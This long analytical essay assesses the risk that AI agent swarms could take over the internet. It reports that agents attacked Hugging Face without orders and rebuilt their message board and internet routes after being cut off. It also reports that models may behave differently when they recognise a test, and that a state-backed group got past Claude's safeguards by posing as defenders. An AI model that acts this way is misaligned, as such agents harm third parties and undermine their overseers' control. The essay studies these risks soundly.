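Simulations are better than accidents for comparing models, because researchers can put each model in the same situation many times. The increase is therefore worrying, since it suggests the newer model is more inclined than its predecessors to launch attacks nobody asked for. But the simulation can't show how often Astra would do this to real organisations. A model that recognises a simulation might take risks it would avoid elsewhere, or behave better because it suspects a test. In July, AISI similarly couldn't tell how far the agents understood that their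 targets were real.

Neither test shows how agents behave in ordinary use. Most people don't ask an AI agent to hack anything, and the models they use have safeguards that AISI switched off in July. After the July attack, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

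Even a 100-fold reduction leaves some risk when there are enough agents. Suppose safeguards cut the rate at which agents attack outside systems from one in ten difficult hacking tasks to one in a thousand. A million such tasks would still produce about a thousand attacks. The July incidents matter most for AI companies and their testers, who run the most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

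### People who direct agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had worked out that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It considered that the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an open-weight model without safeguards. It did not mention the possibility that nobody had ordered the attack. The victim of an attack by a swarm of agents may not be able to tell at first whether a person is behind it.

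People already use AI agents to carry out attacks. The best-known case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic says the group used the company's Claude model in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. The group got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security company doing defensive tests.

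Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the campaign, such as claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. Anthropic is describing the misuse of its own product, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check. If its account is right, agents could do most of the work of espionage a year ago, but people still decided whom to attack and when to stop.

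Sabin reports that in early September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. Hackers have also used agents to build surveillance operations and extort companies. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

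Defenders can run into the same safeguards. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the July attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Stronger safeguards on commercial models may therefore do less to stop determined attackers than hoped, and they can slow down the victims.

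OpenAI predicts in its technical report that attackers will refine groups of agents like those in July and use them deliberately. OpenAI has some interest in presenting the July attack as a warning to everybody rather than as its own failure, but the prediction is reasonable. A criminal could give agents the goal of seizing as many devices as possible, without waiting for them to misbehave.

Like botnet operators, most other attackers would lose by disabling the whole internet. Extortionists need victims who can read their demands and send money. Spies need their targets' computers to stay connected so they can keep stealing information. A state that damaged shared routing or naming systems would also disrupt its own banks, companies and government, and risk retaliation from the countries it harmed.

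These incentives do much less to prevent a takeover, because it would leave the internet working. But most criminals have little reason to take over the entire internet, since a few million devices are enough for their attacks and a larger botnet would attract more attention from the police. A state might want access to far more devices as a reserve for a future conflict. It would probably prefer devices in rival countries and would want to keep its access secret.

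An attacker would have more reason to hit a smaller target than the whole internet. Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press, in an article that Gulf News carried, that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, but a human adversary could easily have one, such as ransom money or geopolitics. A government at war might want to cut off its enemy's internet and accept some disruption at home. A small group that wanted chaos would have none of the usual reasons for restraint. Such groups have generally lacked the skill and money for a very large attack, but cheap, capable AI agents could change that.

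People's incentives also limit an attack only while they control it. GTG-1002's operators could have stopped an attack that was about to do too much damage. A criminal who told a swarm to make money and then left it alone would have given up the chance to stop it.

### Damage that spreads beyond its target

An attacker with a narrow goal can cause wide damage if the easiest route to the target runs through something that many others use. The agent in AISI's July test had only the goal of completing one exercise. But if the maintainer had approved its code, anyone who installed the new version of the project could have received that code. An agent can cause this kind of harm without aiming to, if it gives too little weight to other people's safety.

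Damage can also come from the number of agents. By 4 July, in the week before the Hugging Face attack, agents were using OpenAI's internal store of software packages so heavily that it stopped working. The agents themselves relied on the store for packages and for their message board, so they did not benefit from the outage. A public service could fail in the same way if thousands of agents each made demands on it that would be harmless from one agent. Moshe Vardi fears an industrial disaster that no AI planned, caused by the same lack of judgement about side effects.

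Stopping the agents that started an attack may not end it if their tools and stolen logins remain where others can find them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and tools left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. Ordinary malware has long posed the same problem, and NotPetya spread far beyond its apparent target in 2017 without any AI.

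Spillover is more likely to cause an outage than a lasting takeover. Outages get noticed, and the one on 4 July led OpenAI to take the package store offline and rebuild it. An agent that causes damage by accident also has no reason to prolong it. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins on 13 July, one agent just posted on the message board that the login no longer worked.

Agents can be much more persistent about access they still need. After the outage, OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board and closed some of the agents' routes to the internet. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day new agents had built another board and found another way online. A swarm that needed control of many devices for its task might be just as persistent in keeping them, even if the task was trivial.

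## How the likelihood and the damage are estimated

Nobody has ever taken over or disabled the whole internet, so nobody can estimate the risk as a car insurer would, by counting past cases. But statisticians have a rule of thumb that after n years without an event, its yearly chance is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Counting from the Morris worm of 1988 gives 38 years and an upper limit of about 8% a year. That limit is too high to be reassuring, and it assumes that conditions stay the same. Agents that could mount an attack like July's have existed for perhaps a year, and with n = 1 the rule gives a limit of 300%, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

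Assessors therefore use indirect methods, most of which are immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists risk prediction and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as research problems.

### Which outcome, and by when

Much of the public argument compares estimates of different events, which cannot disagree with each other. FutureSearch's 1%, for example, is for a deliberate internet shutdown in response to an AI catastrophe. If AI agents quietly seized a billion devices next spring and governments left the network running, the correct answer to FutureSearch's question would still be "no", so the 1% neither supports nor contradicts Amodei.

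Estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, do not help here either, because they concern different outcomes from a botnet. Axios notes that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

Amodei's warning is about whether a swarm of AI systems could take over the internet. The chance that a takeover happens has to be lower, because something must also cause the swarm to attempt one.

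A usable definition of an AI takeover needs a size, a duration and a deadline. One example would be AI agents controlling at least 100 million devices for 30 days in a row, at some point before 12 September 2027. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but once people accept them, they can find out where they disagree.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate such an outcome is to break it into steps that all have to happen, give each a probability and multiply. For the definition above, five steps might be:

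1. A swarm exists with enough hacking skill.
2. A person orders it to seize devices, or the agents decide to.
3. It obtains computing power that its developer can't switch off.
4. It breaks into devices on many networks faster than people clean them.
5. It keeps 100 million of them for 30 days while defenders try to remove it.

The values in this table are illustrative. They are not estimates of the real risk.

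| Chance of each step | All five steps | Without step 2 (ability only) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% |

Rating each step "likely" instead of "unlikely" raises the final estimate about a thousandfold. Few people can say with confidence whether a step like the third has a 20% or 50% chance, so the estimate can't be precise. The exercise is more useful for showing where people disagree. Thickstun, Hamlen and Lee doubt the third step, Misra and Dhamani doubt the fourth, and Amodei assumes the last two without arguing for them.

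People often forget that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is only correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the hurdles were clearly linked, since a candidate who clears the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

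The steps towards a takeover are linked in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents turn out to be very capable. If they do, each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. Each step alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is now about 16%, about five times the 3% in the table. Defences can also be linked to earlier steps, since the swarm's early success could make the last step harder if a serious attack made governments and carriers cooperate.

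Alternative routes also raise the estimate. Agents might spread through household devices, rented servers or a widely used software supplier. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 9%. But real routes share steps, which limits the total. If every route ends with the same struggle to keep control of the devices, and the agents have a 50% chance of winning it, the total can't exceed 50%, however many routes there are.

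Estimates also depend on the time window. A constant 3% chance per year comes to about 1.5% over six months and 26% over ten years. Two people could therefore hold the same view even if one calls a takeover "very unlikely" and the other calls it "a serious possibility", because the first may be thinking of next year and the second of the 2030s. In reality, the yearly chance would also change as models and defences improve.

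The method has a built-in bias because an assessor can nearly always split a step in two, and the total falls if neither half gets a probability close to 100%. A sceptic can reach a tiny total by adding steps, and a worried person can reach a large one by adding routes. Any total is suspect if the assessor hasn't listed the steps or routes behind it.

### What the Critical threshold measures

Capability tests can replace guesses about the first step with evidence. AI companies set thresholds in advance for when results should count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, for each kind of ability it tracks. A model is High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

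In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real and critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise new strategies for a complete cyberattack on well-protected targets and carry them out, when a person gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It had rated all its earlier models High or lower. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

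Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, which worried OpenAI, the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 component that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The rest of the evidence came from the expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

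OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met. Its plain-language summary, that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, is closest to the condition about flaws. The published examples fall a little short of that, because they cover one browser, one operating system and one browser component, while the definition requires "many" systems, and because experts led some of the work. The company may well have unpublished evidence. From outside, the designation looks like a cautious and reasonable judgement rather than the automatic result of a test score.

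The label is also narrower than it sounds, because neither condition covers seizing millions of devices, hiding on them or surviving a clean-up. The framework includes the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown" and acquire resources, which matters more for a persistent botnet, but the 2025 version treats this only as a subject for research. It set no High or Critical threshold for this ability because OpenAI considered its account of how such harm would happen too immature. Astra's rating is therefore strong evidence about one step but very little evidence about the last one.

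OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated Critical presents "a meaningful risk" of such harm if nobody adds safeguards. The framework doesn't express that risk as a percentage, so the rating isn't a forecast of how likely the harm is.

The company also decides what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls and then judged the safeguards good enough for release. An internal group advises on such decisions, the company's leaders make them and a committee of the board oversees them. This process may have worked well in this case, but a threshold that the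 same company defines, tests and acts on gives outsiders less assurance than, say, an aircraft certificate.

### The international scientific assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, is the nearest thing to an official scientific view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. They were much less sure that AI had made attacks more frequent or severe. Recorded attacks had increased, but better detection could explain part of the rise.

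They thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but that its contribution to data theft and the development of new attacks was probably secondary to other causes. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

They were more reassuring about autonomy. They knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world, and they thought current models were too large to put inside malicious software. They defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is either impossible or extremely costly. This would require AI systems that have sufficient abilities, tend to use them harmfully, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. They concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level required.

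Those findings rest on evidence published before December 2025, and some are now out of date. The July attack was largely autonomous, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built carried a model onto machines with a suitable graphics processor. Axios cited the assessment in September as evidence about "today's systems", but its evidence was already nine months old and the models it covered had been replaced.

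The definitions have remained more useful. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, the July incident was not a loss of control, because OpenAI could stop its agents and eventually did. A botnet that agents ran from hijacked servers might qualify, since regaining control could be extremely costly even if it wasn't impossible. Their three conditions also help explain why sensible people argue about different things. The Critical rating is about ability, AISI's tests of unrequested attacks are about tendency, and the sceptics' points about computing power and diverse networks are about opportunity.

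Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They report that some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because of how bad it would be. With experts so divided and so little data, an official percentage would mostly have reflected which experts took part.

They also warn about an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave outside the tests. Tests can overstate a model's abilities if it saw the questions in training, or understate them if the testers didn't give it the right tools. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a dangerous tendency could stay hidden until release.

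### Experts' percentages and forecasting questions

Experts who give percentages disagree widely. Axios collected several estimates of p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.99%, Elon Musk's is around 20% and Amodei's is between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

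Hinton is right that these numbers are guesses, but a guess by someone who knows the subject can still be useful. An assessor can improve such guesses by asking experts the same precisely worded question before they hear each other's answers. The assessor can also ask them test questions whose answers the assessor already knows, and give less weight to experts who turn out to be overconfident. The published p(doom) figures were not produced this way, and nobody seems to have used this method for a takeover of the internet.

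Forecasting questions add a deadline and a rule for deciding who was right. Over many questions, researchers can check whether events that a forecaster gave a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. This check works much less well for rare events. If 100 independent events each have a true chance of 3%, then about one time in five at most one of them will happen, and a forecaster who gave each one a 1% chance would look very accurate. Nobody can check a forecast this way for a harm that can happen only once.

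Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking about milder events that should come first, such as whether agents will build a botnet of more than ten million devices without orders, or whether a small model will copy itself across a defended network. These questions would resolve sooner, and several surprises in the same direction would be a good reason to revise the larger estimate. FutureSearch's 1% estimate, for instance, is based partly on how heavily the 2025 espionage campaign relied on people, but the agents in July relied on people far less.

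### Government registers and insurers' models

Governments rank risks to decide what to prepare for. The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood score covers two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. A likelihood score of 3 means a 1% to 5% chance, and a score of 4 means 5% to 25%.

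These broad bands are precise enough for planning, since a hospital needs backup communications whether the chance is 2% or 4%. But the scores can mislead if the reader overlooks the time window. The constant 3% a year from the earlier example comes to about 6% over two years, so the same danger would score 3 over one year and 4 over the register's two. The 2023 edition scored cyberattacks on particular kinds of infrastructure but treated AI as a long-running "chronic" risk outside the scoring, so the lack of a score for an AI takeover doesn't mean that officials consider it impossible.

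Insurers need to estimate the size of a loss as well as its likelihood. Their catastrophe models simulate thousands of possible events and calculate, for each one, which customers depend on the failed system, how long they could manage without it and what their policies would pay. The result is a curve that gives the yearly chance of losing more than any given amount. A "one-in-200-year" loss is one with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year.

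Modellers can check such a curve for hurricanes against more than a century of storms, but for cyberattacks they have only a handful of large events, all fairly recent, and the technology has changed since most of them. Cyberattack models are good at tracing who depends on whom, which helps in estimating the damage if a large provider fails. They are much weaker at estimating how often attackers will try and succeed, and a model based on past attackers can't easily account for a swarm that attacks without orders.

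Insured losses also omit much of the damage, because many cyber policies exclude acts of war and failures of core infrastructure such as power grids and internet carriers. If the whole internet went down for a week, insurers might therefore pay little, so a low insured loss would be poor evidence that the outage did little harm.

### Testing "hundreds of billions of dollars"

Amodei calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack "minimal" and puts the potential damage from a takeover at hundreds of billions of dollars. He shows no calculation for the larger figure, but past events and insurers' scenarios give some idea of whether it is reasonable.

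NotPetya is probably the most expensive known cyberattack. On 27 June 2017, attackers spread it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. The malware moved from computer to computer inside company networks, destroyed data and displayed a fake ransom demand. Companies far from Ukraine lost thousands of machines within hours.

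*The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018), a *Wired* article, reports a White House estimate that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in total damage. It also lists losses at six large companies, the largest being $870 million at the drug maker Merck. These losses add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the total is an estimate of losses elsewhere. Even the company figures aren't settled, since Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

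The accidental CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what happens when many business computers stop at once. Delta Air Lines reported losing about $500 million over five days. Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, used a model to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The estimate also leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

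Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published scenarios for events that haven't happened. *Cloud Down* (2018), produced with the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, covers a leading cloud provider going offline in the United States for three to six days. *Bashe Attack* (2019), from a research project that Lloyd's supported, describes malicious software that spreads by email and locks about 30 million devices within 24 hours. In 2023 Lloyd's and Cambridge researchers modelled an attack on a major payments system.

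| Event | Loss | Where the figure comes from | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide | Government estimate after a real attack | The attack and recovery; no fixed end date |
| CrowdStrike, 2024: Delta | About $500 million | Company's report of its own loss | Five days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024: largest US companies | $5.4 billion | Model of a real outage | The outage and its direct effects |
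| *Cloud Down* | About $7 billion to $15 billion in the US | Model of an imagined outage | An outage of three to six days |
| *Bashe Attack* | $85 billion to $193 billion worldwide | Model of an imagined attack | One outbreak and the business it interrupts |
| Payments attack | $3.5 trillion worldwide | Model of an imagined attack | Five years |

The low end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions" of dollars, $200 billion, is about 20 times the estimate for NotPetya, so no cyberattack on record comes close to it. It is slightly above the top of the range in *Bashe Attack* and far below the headline figure for the payments scenario. That figure covers five years of lost economic output worldwide, averaging about $700 billion a year, and the scenario's results range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. Comparing the headline figure directly with NotPetya's would make the imagined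 attack look worse than it is, because the NotPetya estimate doesn't include years of lost output across the world economy.

The number of devices gives another rough check. Dividing the $5.4 billion in losses by the 8.5 million computers that crashed in July 2024 gives about $635 per device. This is too low, because the losses cover only some US companies while the devices were spread worldwide. At that rate, $200 billion of damage would require disabling about 315 million devices. *Bashe Attack* implies between $2,800 and $6,400 per device, which lowers the number to between 31 and 71 million. On either estimate, an attacker would have to disable many times more devices than Aisuru and KimWolf ever held, but these would be anywhere from well under 1% to a few per cent of the billions online.

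All these machines were business computers that stopped working or would have stopped. A hijacked web camera that still records costs its owner almost nothing until somebody uses it in an attack. If a takeover forced people to replace a billion devices at $50 each (an invented figure), they would spend $50 billion. To cause hundreds of billions in damage, the swarm would probably also have to destroy data, stop essential services or stay long enough to make many companies disconnect. A figure that high is therefore plausible for a very destructive attack but rather high for a quiet takeover.

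Smaller claims need less evidence. Rahul Madduluri told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage". That amount is believable because NotPetya did about that much damage without AI, but this doesn't show that today's agents could do the same.

Multiplying likelihood by damage gives an expected loss. With the illustrative 3% and $200 billion, it is about $6 billion, roughly Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike. If the damage stays at $200 billion, a likelihood of 0.03% gives about $60 million and 33% gives about $66 billion. A government could justify very different spending depending on which likelihood it used. Expected loss also leaves out how severe the worst outcome would be. A country can absorb a $6 billion loss much more easily than it can accept a small chance of a loss that its hospitals and banks can't recover from.

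### Weighing what people say

With so little data, most readers will rely on what experts say, and no single profession covers the whole problem. A network engineer knows how carriers filter traffic and what happens when a route disappears but may not know what AI agents have recently learned to do, while an AI researcher may know that but have no experience of keeping a carrier running. Experts are most convincing on the steps that fall within their own work. Misra's comments on router diversity deserve more weight than a general remark from him about the future of AI would, and METR's researchers are more reliable on what agents did in July than on how long a botnet would last.

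Journalists choose which experts to quote. CBS News quoted eight specialists, mostly from universities and research organisations, while Sabin quoted mainly people from security companies. Neither article presents anyone as running a large network, the experience most relevant to whether defenders could regain control. CBS News reports that "many" AI security experts consider an internet takeover unlikely. That may be true, but eight interviews can't show how common the view is, and an editor who wanted a lively argument could have picked eight different people.

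Claims about the risk are easier to assess when people give reasons for them. Greg Notch complained that the idea of a malicious swarm is presented without the reasoning behind it, and the same standard applies to everyone. Matt Chessen of RAND told CBS News that AI will outsmart us, adding "we don't know how, but we know it's going to". He could be right, but his statement contains nothing to check. Thickstun's claim that agents would need scarce chips is easier to test, and researchers have since found it only partly true.

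Companies may also gain from what they say. According to *Rój AI może przejąć kontrolę nad całym internetem*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source development and concentrate enormous technological and economic power in Anthropic's hands. The summary of Amodei's three-step plan includes no ban on open-source development, but the plan does call for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which might protect the leading companies. RMF24 also reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, wants a law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Large companies can usually afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones.

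It is fair to be suspicious of a warning from a company that profits from alarm. That motive can make the warning weaker evidence of danger, or no evidence at all, but it doesn't make it evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a danger a 10% chance before hearing a company's warning. If the company would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the warning should raise the estimate to 50%. If the company profits from alarm and would warn 60% of the time even without a danger, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. If it would warn equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%.

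A person's motives are a reason to check their claims. Some of Amodei's claims have independent support, since people from METR and Redwood Research read the records of the July attack, but his forecast of 6 to 12 months has none. Amodei mentions in the essay that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit, which is candid but isn't evidence for his claims. Palihapitiya's interests deserve the same scrutiny, because an investor in technology companies could lose money if governments slowed the industry down. Interests also don't predict opinions very well. Sabin quotes five people from security companies and training organisations on swarms. All five could profit from fear of hackers, but three played down the warning or stressed its limits.

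Testimony that goes against a person's interests usually counts for more. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council according to Gulf News, called the July attack negligence. That charge embarrasses the company's managers but makes its technology sound less frightening, so it isn't clearly against OpenAI's interests.

A company can also profit from reassurance, especially just before it releases a product. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date" in the same announcement that rated it Critical. To support this claim, it had tested models in a simulation of the July test, with tempting security systems around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. But Astra behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations later that month. The tests put the model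 in different situations, so both results may be accurate. However, OpenAI built its test around the failure it had just spent weeks trying to fix, and it took an outside tester to find that the model could still misbehave in another way.
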